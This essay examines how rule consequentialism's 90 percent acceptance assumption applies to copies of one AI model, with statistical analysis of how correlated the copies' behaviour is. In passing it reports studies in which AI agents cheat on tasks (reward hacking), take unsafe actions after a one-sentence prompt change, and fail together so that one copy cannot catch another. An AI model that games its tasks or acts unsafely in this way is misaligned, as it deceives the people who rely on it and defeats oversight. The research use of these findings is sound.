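# Acceptance-rate assumptions in rule consequentialism when the agents are copies of one AI model

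## Rule consequentialism, its 90 percent assumption and AI copies

Rule consequentialism is a moral theory that judges acts by rules, and rules by their consequences. It holds that people act wrongly when they break the moral code that could be expected to do the most good if society adopted it. Its main rival among consequentialist theories, act consequentialism, holds that an act is wrong whenever the agent could have done something that produced more good. The two theories can disagree about, for example, a theft that would do slightly more good than any alternative. An act consequentialist must approve of the theft, but a rule consequentialist can condemn it because people live better in a society whose members accept a rule against stealing than in one whose members steal whenever they calculate that it would do more good.

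In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), the philosopher Brad Hooker names George Berkeley as arguably the first rule consequentialist. Berkeley held in 1712 that people should frame moral rules for the good of mankind and then let those rules guide their conduct. Most of the modern debate concerns Hooker's version of the theory.

A moral rule has consequences only if people accept it, so anyone who compares codes by their consequences must first assume what share of people accept them. Hooker assumes about 90 percent. The figure suits human beings, who learn morality individually and with mixed success. But companies now run a single AI model as millions of copies, and anyone who uses rule consequentialism to assess a moral code for such a model has to decide what, if anything, the 90 percent figure means for its copies.

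### Hooker's formula

Hooker set out the theory in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the central formula in full. In paraphrase, an act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the one with the highest expected value, measured in well-being with some priority for the worst off, assuming that the overwhelming majority of people everywhere in each new generation internalize it. The burdens of getting people to internalize a code count against it. If several codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality is the ideal code.

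A code's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the evidence. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker explains the preference for expected over actual value with the example of a society that relaxes its sexual prohibitions so that consenting adults may have more pleasure, and then suffers a terrible sexually transmitted disease that nobody predicted. The actual value of the new rules is very low, but Hooker argues that it would be ridiculous to blame people for failing to follow rules they could not have known were better. Since Hooker also wants wrongness and blameworthiness to stay close together, expected value has to determine both.

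The phrase "each new generation" keeps old prejudices out of the calculation. Adults who grew up believing that women should be subservient to men would find a non-sexist code hard to accept, and if that difficulty counted against the code, their sexism would count in favor of a sexist one. The ideal code would also vary with how bad a society's existing morality was, whereas Hooker wants the same code for 1960s Michigan and 1960s Mississippi. He therefore imagines teaching the code to children who have not yet learned any morality and who start out partial to themselves and a few others.

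Teaching a code even to these children has disadvantages, and counting them can change which code is best. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple code A has an expected value of n once people accept it, and a more complicated and demanding code B has a value of n + 5. Getting people to internalize the code subtracts 1 from A's value and 7 from B's, so A is better, with a total of n − 1 compared with n − 2. For this reason, Hooker expects the ideal code to be fairly short and only moderately demanding.

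Hooker limits which future generations his formula covers, and the limits matter for AI. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, exclude generations whose natures have been made different from ours by genetic engineering or another technological breakthrough. A footnote in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* excludes generations that come after any development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to internalize. Neither passage is about AI, but a trained model seems to fall under both exclusions. It is not a human child, and a developer pays for a training run once, however many copies follow, whereas Hooker and Fletcher point out that moral teaching must be repeated with every generation of infants. One therefore cannot simply read a code for an AI model off Hooker's formula, but has to examine the reasons for each part of it and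 see which carry over.

### From compliance to acceptance

Early rule consequentialists compared codes by what would happen if people complied with them, meaning that they acted as the rules require, whatever their motive. Later writers, including Hooker, ask instead what would happen if people accepted the rules. According to Holly Smith's *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, Hooker takes accepting, or internalizing, a code to include being disposed to comply with it, to think well of others who comply, to feel guilt or shame at breaking it and to resent others' breaking it, as well as believing that these dispositions are justified.

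The change was needed because rules affect people in ways other than through the acts they prescribe. For example, just knowing that one's neighbors accept a rule against assault is reassuring. Rules can also have costs that a test based only on acts would miss. Hooker imagines that the only way to get everyone to comply perfectly with "maximize the good, impartially considered" is to make everyone care equally about everyone, and that human beings can do this only by caring weakly. Everyone would then comply with the rule, but they would be apathetic.

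Accepting a code also does not guarantee complying with it. Smith notes that a person who sincerely accepts a code may still misapply it, or give in to temptation for the sake of self or family. A society in which everyone accepts a rule against lying could therefore contain many lies. In the human debate this gap is usually a side issue, since acceptance and compliance tend to rise and fall together, but they need not do so among copies of an AI model.

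### Why not suppose that everyone accepts the code?

Hooker's main objection to assuming that everybody accepts the code concerns punishment, although the assumption is the simplest one and has some appeal, since moral rules are meant for everybody. Suppose every adult had internalized the rules against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking so deeply that nobody ever broke them, and everyone knew this. Rules about punishing offenders would then have little or no use, but would still take time and effort to teach. A code without them would therefore score higher than a code with them, and the theory would select a morality with no provision for wrongdoers. Real teaching never works that well. Some pupils learn slightly different rules, or seriously mistaken ones. Others learn the right rules but lack the motivation to follow them, and a few end up with no moral motivation at all.

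Suppose, using invented numbers, that teaching a rule about wrongdoers imposes a burden of 1 unit, and that the rule brings 0.2 units of benefit for every percentage point of the population that does wrong. With no wrongdoers, the rule produces a net loss of 1. With 10 percent, it brings 2 units of benefit, for a net gain of 1. It breaks even at 5 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on *why* people do wrong, which points to a weakness in the argument. Hooker's perfect world has full compliance because Hooker stipulates that people there accept the code very deeply. If everyone accepted the code but some people still broke it, rules about punishment would still be useful.

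A second argument against supposing universal acceptance comes from Derek Parfit, and it concerns violence. Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, retells it. If everyone accepted the rule "never use violence", things would plausibly go as well as they could, because there would be no attackers to resist. A rule consequentialist who supposes universal acceptance must then say that pacifism is morally required of us now, in a world that has plenty of attackers. Even a convinced pacifist should find that a bad explanation, Perl adds, since it treats actual violence as irrelevant. Philosophers call this the ideal world objection: a rule may be excellent if everyone follows it and terrible to follow when others do not. (Some have extended it to every version of the theory that rests on a supposed level of acceptance.)

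An obvious repair is to amend the pacifist rule so that it permits violence against the violent. Perl explains why this fails if the theory assumes that everyone accepts the code. In a world without attackers, the permission is never used, so the amended rule and the plain pacifist rule have equally good results, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Once the effort of teaching the rules is counted, plain pacifism seems to be the better rule, because the amended rule is longer and so a little harder to learn.

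Supposing that some people reject the code deals with both difficulties, because it puts offenders and attackers into the imagined world, where rules for dealing with them can be useful. Hooker adds that this does not condone the people who reject the code. He considers them morally mistaken and includes them to leave room for rules about how to respond to them.

### The case for 90 percent

Hooker sets the vague "overwhelming majority" at 90 percent. In a passage from the 2000 book that Hooker and Fletcher quote, Hooker defends this number as a compromise. It should be close enough to 100 percent to preserve the idea that moral rules are for acceptance by the whole of human society, but far enough below to bring out the problems that arise when some people do not comply, which on Hooker's view "should not be thought of as incidental." The 90 percent applies within each socio-economic group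 of each society, so the rejecters are not, for example, all rich. Hooker and Fletcher concede that *approximately* 90 percent might have been better in the original formula.

Hooker and Fletcher say that Hooker followed Richard Brandt in using this number. Brandt, an American philosopher, had defended a similar theory since the middle of the twentieth century. He judged a moral code by what would happen if it had "currency" in a society. According to Rosati (2005), in *Brandt, R. B. (1910–1997)*, a code has currency when a high proportion of adults subscribe to its rules and recognize that people accept those rules. Mutual awareness was thus part of the idea from early on, and it matters because a code's benefits come partly from people knowing what to expect of one another.

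Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that the choice of 90 percent is arbitrary, asking why it should not be 99, 75 or 25 percent. Smith makes the same objection with closer figures (88, 89, 91 and 92 percent), on the principle that nothing so important about morality should depend on an arbitrary choice. Ridge also argued that a code designed for 90 percent acceptance may suit other levels badly. For example, the ideal code might forbid preaching morality to the rest where nearly everyone already accepts good rules, because it looks arrogant, but require it as a necessary evil in a society where only 60 percent accept them.

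Hooker and Fletcher reply that the charge of arbitrariness has very little force unless the rules selected by the 90 percent test have implausible implications, and they deny that the preaching case reveals any. The ideal code will already contain a rule requiring people to do good for others up to some limit of self-sacrifice. That rule requires preaching in the 60 percent society if preaching would do enough good and nothing else would do more.

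This answers the example better than the complaint. In the invented case above, the rule about wrongdoers did more good than harm only when more than 5 percent of people did wrong. If the rejecters are the wrongdoers, the ideal code includes the rule at 90 percent acceptance but not at 99. The two pressures rule out 100 percent and 50 percent but leave a range of permissible rates, and different rates within that range can lead to different codes. Hooker can accept this because every rate in the range keeps the more valuable rules about offenders. Others have preferred to change the test, and Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, tabulates five ways of setting the rate, including Hooker's. All five, like the arguments for and against them, assume that some people can accept a code while others do not.

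### Copies of a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and software agents, is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what should come next. Many billions of numbers, called weights, determine the function. During training, the developer's software gradually adjusts the weights using vast amounts of text and many graded attempts at tasks, until the model responds more or less as the developer wants. The developer then loads the same weights onto many machines. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model.

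Copies of one model share the same weights, w, but each has its own input, x. The input includes any operator instructions, the record of the session so far, and the current material, which might be a customer's complaint for one copy and a page of faulty code for another. A copy's output y is drawn from a probability distribution p(y | x, w). Two copies with the same input may still produce different outputs, since the software usually picks at random among the likely continuations, but the probability of each output is the same for both.

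The weights therefore fix how the model would respond to any input, including inputs that never arise. This pattern of responses is the model's disposition, and every copy has it. If a training run instills honesty badly, every copy has the same defect, including those that will never have occasion to lie, whereas a child who learns honesty badly doesn't pass the defect on to classmates. Further training produces new weights and so, for the purpose of counting which agents accept which rules, a different model.

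Copies of one model do not necessarily behave alike. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments on groups of AI agents that ran the same model and had opportunities to cheat on their task. Among agents working singly, 4 of 68 (6 percent) cheated when given an empty record of past work to read, and 30 of 68 (44 percent) cheated when the record contained only a sentence of acceptance. The weights were the same in both cases. All the agents had one disposition throughout, which was to cheat rarely in the first situation and often in the second, so the sentence did not turn some honest copies into dishonest ones. The percentages measure compliance, which can take any value even when every agent has the same disposition.

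Researchers already write moral codes for models in terms similar to Hooker's. For example, the constitution for a consequentialist agent in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes an article under which acts are wrong when they violate rules whose public acceptance yields the best results. But no published work seems to apply the debate about acceptance rates to copies of an AI model, so the difficulty described next is an inference from Hooker's and Smith's definitions.

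On those definitions, to accept a code is to have certain dispositions and to believe them justified. Whether a model can believe any such thing is an open question, but the dispositions alone raise a problem for the 90 percent assumption. Hooker's missing 10 percent are people in whom moral teaching failed while it succeeded in their neighbors. Copies of one model all share the same training, so its success or failure in instilling the dispositions, even if partial, is the same in every copy. The share of copies that accept the code would therefore seem to be either 100 percent or zero, and it is unclear what it would mean to suppose that 90 percent of them accept it.

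## Deciding what the acceptance rate counts

Suppose moral teaching has an independent 90 percent chance of succeeding with each of a million children. The number who grow up accepting the code will then almost certainly be within about a thousand of 900,000. For people, a 90 percent chance of acceptance and a 90 percent share of accepters are therefore nearly equivalent, and writers on rule consequentialism have had little need to say which they mean. With copies of an AI model, the chance and the share can differ. "90 percent" could refer to the share of agents that accept the code, the share of running copies that do, the share of occasions on which the model's disposition leads to compliance, or the probability that training produced the intended disposition.

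### Agents, copies, occasions and probabilities

The share of agents is a natural measure of acceptance among people, but applying it to AI requires deciding what counts as one agent. Suppose all 900 people in a town accept a code and one AI model rejects it. If the model counts as one agent, because it has a single disposition, 99.9 percent of the town's agents accept the code. If every running copy counts, acceptance is 90 percent with 100 copies running and 50 percent with 900. A company could start the extra 800 copies in an afternoon, which would lower acceptance by 40 points even though no one had changed their mind.

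Counting only the copies avoids this problem, but if they all run on the same weights, the accepting share can only be zero or 100 percent. It can fall in between if a company runs several models side by side. For example, nine-tenths of its sessions might run on new weights with the intended disposition and the rest on older weights without it. That would be a real case of 90 percent acceptance, but unlike in the human case, the company would know which copies are the rejecters and could replace them.

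Smith already lets the rate cover occasions as well as agents. If a code requires people to keep their promises, 60 percent acceptance can mean that 60 percent of agents accept this obligation, or that agents accept it on 60 percent of the occasions on which they have made a promise, or some mixture. Smith moves freely between these, but for copies the difference is large. A single disposition, which every copy has, can lead to compliance on 90 percent of occasions, so on this reading one model really can be at 90 percent. (Smith counts the occasions on which an agent accepts the obligation. With a model, it is easier to count those on which it complies.)

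The acceptance rate then depends on the model's work as much as on the model. In the cheating experiments, 94 percent of the agents working singly were honest after reading an empty record, and 56 percent were honest after reading a sentence of acceptance. If nine in ten agents read the empty record and the rest read the sentence, about 90 percent would be honest overall. If half read each, only 75 percent would be honest, even though the weights would be the same. Any copy would have been just as likely to cheat in the same situation, so the 10 percent who cheat in the first case are not bad copies.

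That leaves the probability that training worked. The closest argument in the existing debate is Tobia's, about teaching methods. Timothy Miller had proposed calculating a code's acceptance rate from the methods used to teach and enforce it, and Tobia objects that nobody can be sure the intended method will be the one used. Tobia imagines a case where the intended method has a 60 percent chance of being used, and three others have chances of 20, 10 and 10 percent. One of the codes is worth 8 units under the intended method but only 2 under either of the least likely ones. Similarly, an AI developer aims at one disposition but may get another, and every copy will have whichever one results.

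If 90 percent is a probability, it needs a different justification. Hooker's reasons for choosing the number support assuming that a certain share of people accept the code. They have no bearing on whether a particular training run succeeded, which has to be judged from evidence. Hooker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that expected value calculations should use rational or justified estimates of probability, probably tied to the evidence available at the time, even if some people have overlooked it. Good test results might therefore justify a developer in assuming 97 percent, and poor ones only 60, whatever the developer believes. The figure may be hard to estimate, but it isn't arbitrary in the way Ridge and Smith complained of.

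### How far the accepting share can stray from 90 percent

A standard formula from statistics shows how the probability and the share differ. Its application to acceptance rates is derived here, not taken from the literature on rule consequentialism.

Suppose there are n agents, each of which accepts the code with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if one agent's acceptance has no bearing on another's and 1 if they always accept or reject together. Write Xᵢ = 1 if agent i accepts and Xᵢ = 0 if not. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of agents has covariance r·p(1 − p). The accepting share is the sum of all the Xᵢ divided by n. To get its variance, one adds n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by n²:

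Variance of the accepting share = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the actual share tends to lie from p. For p = 0.9 it has these values, in percentage points:

| Correlation r | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

With a million independent agents, the share is almost certain to be between 89.9 and 90.1 percent. With even a small correlation r between agents, the variance approaches r·p(1 − p) as n grows, so beyond a certain point, adding agents no longer brings the share any closer to 90 percent. At a correlation of 0.1, the share among a million agents varies as much as it would among ten independent ones. People are not fully independent either, since many of them share schools, churches and newspapers, but they are spread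 across a great many of each.

At a correlation of 1, there is a 90 percent chance that all the agents accept the code and a 10 percent chance that none do. Average acceptance is 90 percent, but the actual rate is always either 100 percent or zero. If acceptance is a matter of disposition, it is perfectly correlated across copies of one model. Their compliance may be less closely correlated because they meet different situations, and how much less would have to be measured.

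The average level of compliance and the correlation between copies do not determine how bad the worst case is. Suppose a very large number of copies have an average compliance of 90 percent and a correlation of 0.1. These figures fit a population in which 93 percent of copies comply with probability 0.9, and 62 percent comply otherwise. They also fit one with a 90 percent chance that the copies act independently and 90 percent comply, a 9 percent chance that every copy complies, and a 1 percent chance that none does. The standard deviation is 9.5 points in both cases, but the lowest possible compliance is 62 percent in the first and zero in the second. Anyone worried about disasters therefore needs to know the probability of each level of compliance, not only the mean and the correlation.

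Smith remarks in a note that some codes may have "feasibility gaps", meaning levels of acceptance that they cannot reach. For copies of a single model, every code has a gap covering all levels between zero and 100 percent. This is awkward for Hooker because of an argument he and Fletcher make against Ridge, who would judge codes by their average expected value across all levels of acceptance. They point out that a code could win because of its high value at a level that "in fact cannot occur", and that it would be strange to follow the code for that reason. If 90 percent acceptance cannot occur among copies, the same objection applies to judging a code for them at 90 percent.

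Hooker could answer that the 90 percent figure is only meant to ensure that the imagined world contains offenders, not to forecast acceptance. But rules about offenders are useful only where some agents follow the rules and can resist, punish or persuade those who break them. If the copies either all accept the code or all reject it, a world containing only copies will never have both rejecters and accepters to deal with them. Such rules might still be useful where accepting copies sometimes fail to comply, or where there are people as well as copies.

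### People and copies together

Suppose that copies of one model make 30 percent of the decisions a code covers, and that people make the other 70 percent and comply 60 percent of the time. For simplicity, assume also that the copies always comply if training worked and never comply if it failed. People's compliant decisions are 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the total. The copies add another 30 points if training worked, so total compliance is 72 percent if it worked and 42 percent if it failed. With a 90 percent chance that training worked, average compliance is 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 42 = 69 percent, although neither outcome produces that level.

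An average can be legitimate even if it matches no possible outcome. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an act with a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 percent chance of one worth −3. The act's expected value is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, although neither outcome is worth 0.2. Hooker averages the *values* of the outcomes, whereas someone who asks how good a code would be at 69 percent compliance has first averaged the *rates* and then valued the result. The two procedures are sure to agree only if every additional percentage point of compliance adds the same value.

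A code's value at the average compliance rate often differs from the average of its values at the possible rates. Smith discusses a case of Hooker's in which a river stays healthy if at least 90 percent of the industries along it dispose of their waste elsewhere, and becomes dangerously polluted if fewer do. Suppose instead that the threshold is 70 percent and that a mixed population of people and copies makes the decisions, with a 90 percent chance of 72 percent compliance and a 10 percent chance of 42 percent. Average compliance is then 69 percent, and an evaluator using that figure would conclude that the river becomes polluted, though it has a 90 percent chance of staying healthy. If the threshold were 50 percent, the same evaluator would conclude that the river stays healthy and overlook a 10 percent chance of pollution. The evaluator should instead calculate the code's value at 72 percent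 and at 42 percent, then average the results with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

The example still works if the copies are less extreme, complying on 95 percent of occasions if training worked and on 50 percent if it failed. Total compliance is then 70.5 or 57 percent, a gap of 13.5 points instead of 30. The share of occasions on which the copies comply now determines total compliance in each case, while the probability that training worked determines how much weight each case gets. An evaluator needs both numbers and should keep them separate.

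This matters more when the copies make a larger share of the decisions. The gap between the two levels of total compliance equals the copies' share of decisions multiplied by the difference successful training makes to their compliance. In the original example, the gap would be 80 points if the copies made 80 percent of the decisions. It would be only 3 points if they made 3 percent, and treating the whole population as if it had a single rate would then usually do little harm.

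### Who the rejecters are

Even a single, attainable rate doesn't specify who rejects the rule. Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, considers a rule that requires the richest tenth of people to give half of what they earn to charity, and supposes that 90 percent of people accept it. The rule raises a large sum if the rejecters are the poorest tenth, since everyone it applies to accepts it, but nothing if they are the richest tenth. Podgorski presents this as a problem for every version of rule consequentialism that relies on an acceptance rate below 100 percent.

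Hooker's requirement that the 90 percent hold within each socio-economic group handles this example quite well. It means that nine-tenths of the wealthiest people accept the rule, so charities should get roughly nine-tenths of the money. Hooker and Fletcher also rely on it when they count the burdens of a demanding rule about helping others, which must include the burden of teaching the rule to the poor as well as the rich.

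A group made up of copies of one model cannot meet the requirement, because the acceptance rate within it is either zero or 100 percent. Rejecters could still be concentrated in the groups that use the model most if each copy counted as part of the group of people it works for, which one might propose because copies have no income and so do not form a socio-economic group. If training failed, the copies in every group would reject the code. A group in which copies make up 5 percent of the agents could still reach 90 percent acceptance, but one in which they make up half could not get above 50 percent.

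Copies that reject a rule would also be concentrated in particular jobs, since companies tend to give copies of a model the same kind of work. Suppose a bank has 1,000 agents, 100 of which are copies that screen all the loan applications, and its code contains a rule about treating applicants fairly. If only the copies reject the code, 90 percent of the agents accept it, but no applicant is sure of fair treatment. If the 100 rejecters are instead people in the bank's other departments, acceptance is still 90 percent, but every application goes to a screener that accepts the rule.

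Ridge recognized that different sets of agents could make up the same acceptance rate, but thought the results would usually be much the same. Smith calls this implausible. Ridge's assumption is a reasonable approximation when the rejecters are scattered through a large population, as they might be if moral teaching failed at random, but a poor one for copies of a model, where the same failure affects every agent doing a certain job. An evaluator should therefore ask which decisions the copies make, as well as how many.

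### Whether the theory covers AI at all

Whether a trained model should fall under Hooker's exclusion of generations with altered natures depends on why he made the exclusion. Arneson (2005) argued, in Podgorski's summary, that the theory's advice is too sensitive to facts about future technological innovations. Suppose that people a century from now will be able to instill any moral code in a child with almost no effort. If the formula covers their generations as well as ours, a very demanding code might come out best because it is so easy to teach later on, and it would then bind people today, who would find it very hard to learn. Hooker replied in the same year by excluding generations that come after such a development.

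*Rule-Consequentialism and Irrelevant Others* (Portmore 2009) argues that the amendment is not enough, because people who learn morality easily might already exist elsewhere. Portmore imagines a planet, Zargon, that has ten times as many people as Earth and has long used preprogrammed microchips to instill moral codes. For Earth alone, code M is worth 1,500 units and the more demanding code E is worth 1,000, so M is the ideal code. With Zargon included, M is worth 21,000 and E is worth 173,000, so E is the ideal code. People on Earth would then have to make E's larger sacrifices because of a population they can never affect, which Portmore finds implausible.

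Copies of an AI model would have much the same effect if they counted as part of "everyone everywhere", because they are numerous and a single training run serves them all. The copies might make a code the best one overall even if it takes too much effort to teach to children, and the children would have to live by it. Hooker's amendment prevents this, since trained models, unlike Zargon's microchips, are a new development. However, its wording excludes whole generations that come after the development. If training a model counts as an easier way of internalizing a code, a literal reader might exclude all the human children born since. The sensible interpretation excludes the models but still counts the children.

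If models are not part of "everyone", the ideal code is a code for people. The evaluator treats what copies do, like what other machines do, as part of the circumstances in which people follow their rules. The code could still contain rules about how people should build and use models, but it would not say what a copy ought to do, and the acceptance rate would not count copies. Anyone who doubts that models are moral agents may be content with this. The Stanford entry's phrase "new generations of humans" fits this view, though Portmore notes that Hooker never says whether "everyone" means human beings or all moral agents.

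The alternative is to evaluate a code for models separately. According to the Stanford entry, some rule consequentialists allow different codes for small groups or even for individuals. Hooker does not, at least for basic moral rules, and Portmore suspects that separate codes for different species would be implausible. He asks why two species that live together as equal members of one moral community should have distinct codes merely because they cannot interbreed.

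Hooker counts the burden of getting people to internalize a code, and stipulates how acceptance is spread across groups, because both affect which code is best. Both are very different for copies, so rule consequentialists have reason to expect a different code to be best for them. Portmore's objection still has some force where people and copies deal with each other. For example, a shared rule about keeping agreements is likely to work better than two conflicting rules. A code for copies might therefore share the human code's basic prohibitions but differ in how demanding and complicated it is.

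A separate evaluation of this kind goes beyond Hooker's formula but is still rule consequentialist. Podgorski similarly argues that versions of the theory that hold present technology fixed or consider only the agent's own society may be implausible for other reasons but are still recognizably rule consequentialist. The evaluator could keep Hooker's 90 percent as an assumption about the people among whom the copies work. For the copies themselves, the evaluator would need to estimate the probability that they have the intended disposition, based on evidence about the training.

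## Measuring how alike the copies are in what they do

Every copy of a model has the same disposition, but an evaluator also needs to know how often copies break a rule at the same time, because the copies that comply can report or resist the few that don't. If all of them break the rule together, only people can respond.

The copies' weights are identical. When users complained in April 2024 that Anthropic's model Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same unchanging file (quoted in Willison 2024). Copies also don't seem to develop lasting characters of their own. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) reports on simulated traffic in which a language model controlled the cars. In most runs, the model's decisions varied 1.9 to 4.8 times as much from one call to the next as the cars' average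 behavior did from car to car. Differences between copies therefore come mainly from chance and from their inputs, unless a company changes the weights.

### Chance and rounding errors

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, repeating each request 20 times per model across four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests did not get the same treatment in all 20 runs. For example, a model might refuse a request in one run and answer it in another.

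The disagreements were mostly about requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. 89 percent of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Sampling thus makes copies act differently where the model has no firm tendency, but has little effect where it has one, whether good or bad.

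Copies of a model given the same input often produce different texts, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a large open model, given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

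The cause was rounding. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the word the model picks when two are almost equally probable. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that such differences matter more in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of thought. An evaluator can treat rounding as a little extra sampling, since it makes copies differ now and then without giving any of them a different disposition.

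### Wording, length and instructions

Differences in input can have much larger effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts. That is about the rate expected from chance, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 percent of the unedited dilemmas. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts. When the models were asked for verdicts in three different formats, only 35.7 percent matched across all three.

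Rewording can matter even more when a model has to act. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine leading models in three invented jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site, detects a leak, and must decide whether to intervene despite instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation with the same morally relevant facts, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed the rate of a decision by 99 percentage points, which means that nearly all copies would decide differently if the wording changed.

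No study seems to measure directly how copies diverge over long conversations, but some evidence comes from long tasks. *ARIA* (2026) describes using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test the software of car entertainment systems, with six scenarios run five times each. Scenarios of one to three steps always ended the same way. Those of more than seven steps were less stable, mostly because some runs failed to finish, but the runs that reached a verdict agreed. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which repeated 19 tasks ten times each, runs of the same task scored 0.87 for similarity in the sequence of tools they used but only 0.69 for details such as search terms. Copies seem more likely to differ by chance on longer tasks, though mainly in how they carry out a task and whether they complete it.

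Companies that build products on a model, known as operators, usually give it standing instructions in a system prompt. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) reports that leaked system prompts deal mainly with operational matters, not values or refusals. But a small addition can have a large effect. *History Anchors* (2026) describes 100 scenarios in which the record of earlier work contained three harmful steps in a row. Under a neutral system prompt, four leading models never chose an unsafe next action. With one sentence added to the prompt, the same models chose an unsafe action in 91 to 98 percent of scenarios.

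Suppose half of a model's copies had this sentence in their prompts and half did not. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation between two copies with the same prompt in whether they acted unsafely would be 0.83 to 0.96, even on unrelated scenarios. Other instructions may change behavior more narrowly. According to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), system prompts affect a model's willingness to refuse more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One operator's copies may therefore be stricter than another's while sharing many blind spots.

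### Fine-tuned variants and new versions

Operators sometimes fine-tune a model, training it further for their own purposes. The variant counts as a different model but may keep many of the original's faults. No study seems to compare the failures of a model's fine-tuned variants systematically. The closest evidence is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 350 models. Two related models in Meta's Llama series, one of them extended to handle images, gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. That pair may not be typical, and narrow fine-tuning can also cause broad misbehavior that the original lacked.

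Developers replace their own models too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. While an update is rolling out, some users have the old version and others have the new one. Models from the same developer can also differ a great deal. In *History Anchors*, the added sentence raised the rate of unsafe actions by 98 points in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 14 in its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An evaluator should therefore first find out which weights each copy runs on, then test each set of weights separately.

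### What "8 percent of runs" can mean

Test reports often give a single figure, such as "the behavior appeared in 8 percent of runs". Such a figure could mean that every copy has the same 8 percent chance of failing on any input. It could also mean that every copy is certain to fail on 8 percent of inputs and never fails on the others. The average is the same, but groups of copies would behave very differently:

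| | 8 percent chance on every input | Certain failure on 8 percent of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies with unrelated inputs | About 80 fail | About 80 fail |
| 1,000 copies with the same input | About 80 fail | All fail (8 percent chance) or none do (92 percent) |
| Two copies with the same input | Both fail 0.64 percent of the time | Both fail 8 percent of the time |

The last row matters to a company that has one copy check another's work. The second copy catches 92 percent of failures if they are random, but none if they depend on the input.

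The difference also matters when people choose the inputs. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can look for an input that works, then use it repeatedly or publish it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a particular behavior its elicitation probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they find that much of the risk often lies in the few queries where this probability is highest. They estimate these extremes by measuring how the highest probabilities grow as the test set gets larger. In one set of forecasts, they used 900 queries to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

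### Separating the two by repeating scenarios

A test that runs each scenario once cannot distinguish the two interpretations. With 100 scenarios, both predict about eight failures. The evaluator has to run every scenario many times and compare how much the results vary within each scenario with how much they vary between scenarios.

Suppose there are k runs of each scenario, and let f be the share of a scenario's runs that fail. The calculation has three steps:

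- Within-scenario variance: W = the average of f(1 − f) over all scenarios, multiplied by k/(k − 1)
- Between-scenario variance: B = the variance of f across scenarios, minus W/k
- Intraclass correlation = B/(B + W)

The subtraction in the second step removes differences between scenarios that are due only to the limited number of runs. Libert and colleagues make a similar correction when they compare paraphrases.

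For example, 100 scenarios with 20 runs each might produce 160 failures, which is 8 percent of the runs. If every run had the same chance of failing, nearly all the scenarios would have between zero and four failures, and both B and the correlation would be close to zero. If instead eight scenarios failed all 20 times and the other 92 never did, W would be zero and the correlation would be 1.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends the intraclass correlation as a measure of how reliable a test result is. It also measures how alike copies are. Let q be the probability of failure in a given scenario, and p the average of q over all scenarios. The probability that two copies in the same scenario both fail is the average of q², so their covariance is the average of q² minus p², which is the variance of q between scenarios. Dividing this by p(1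 − p), the variance of a single run, gives the intraclass correlation. This is the correlation r in the earlier variance formula, for copies that face the same scenario.

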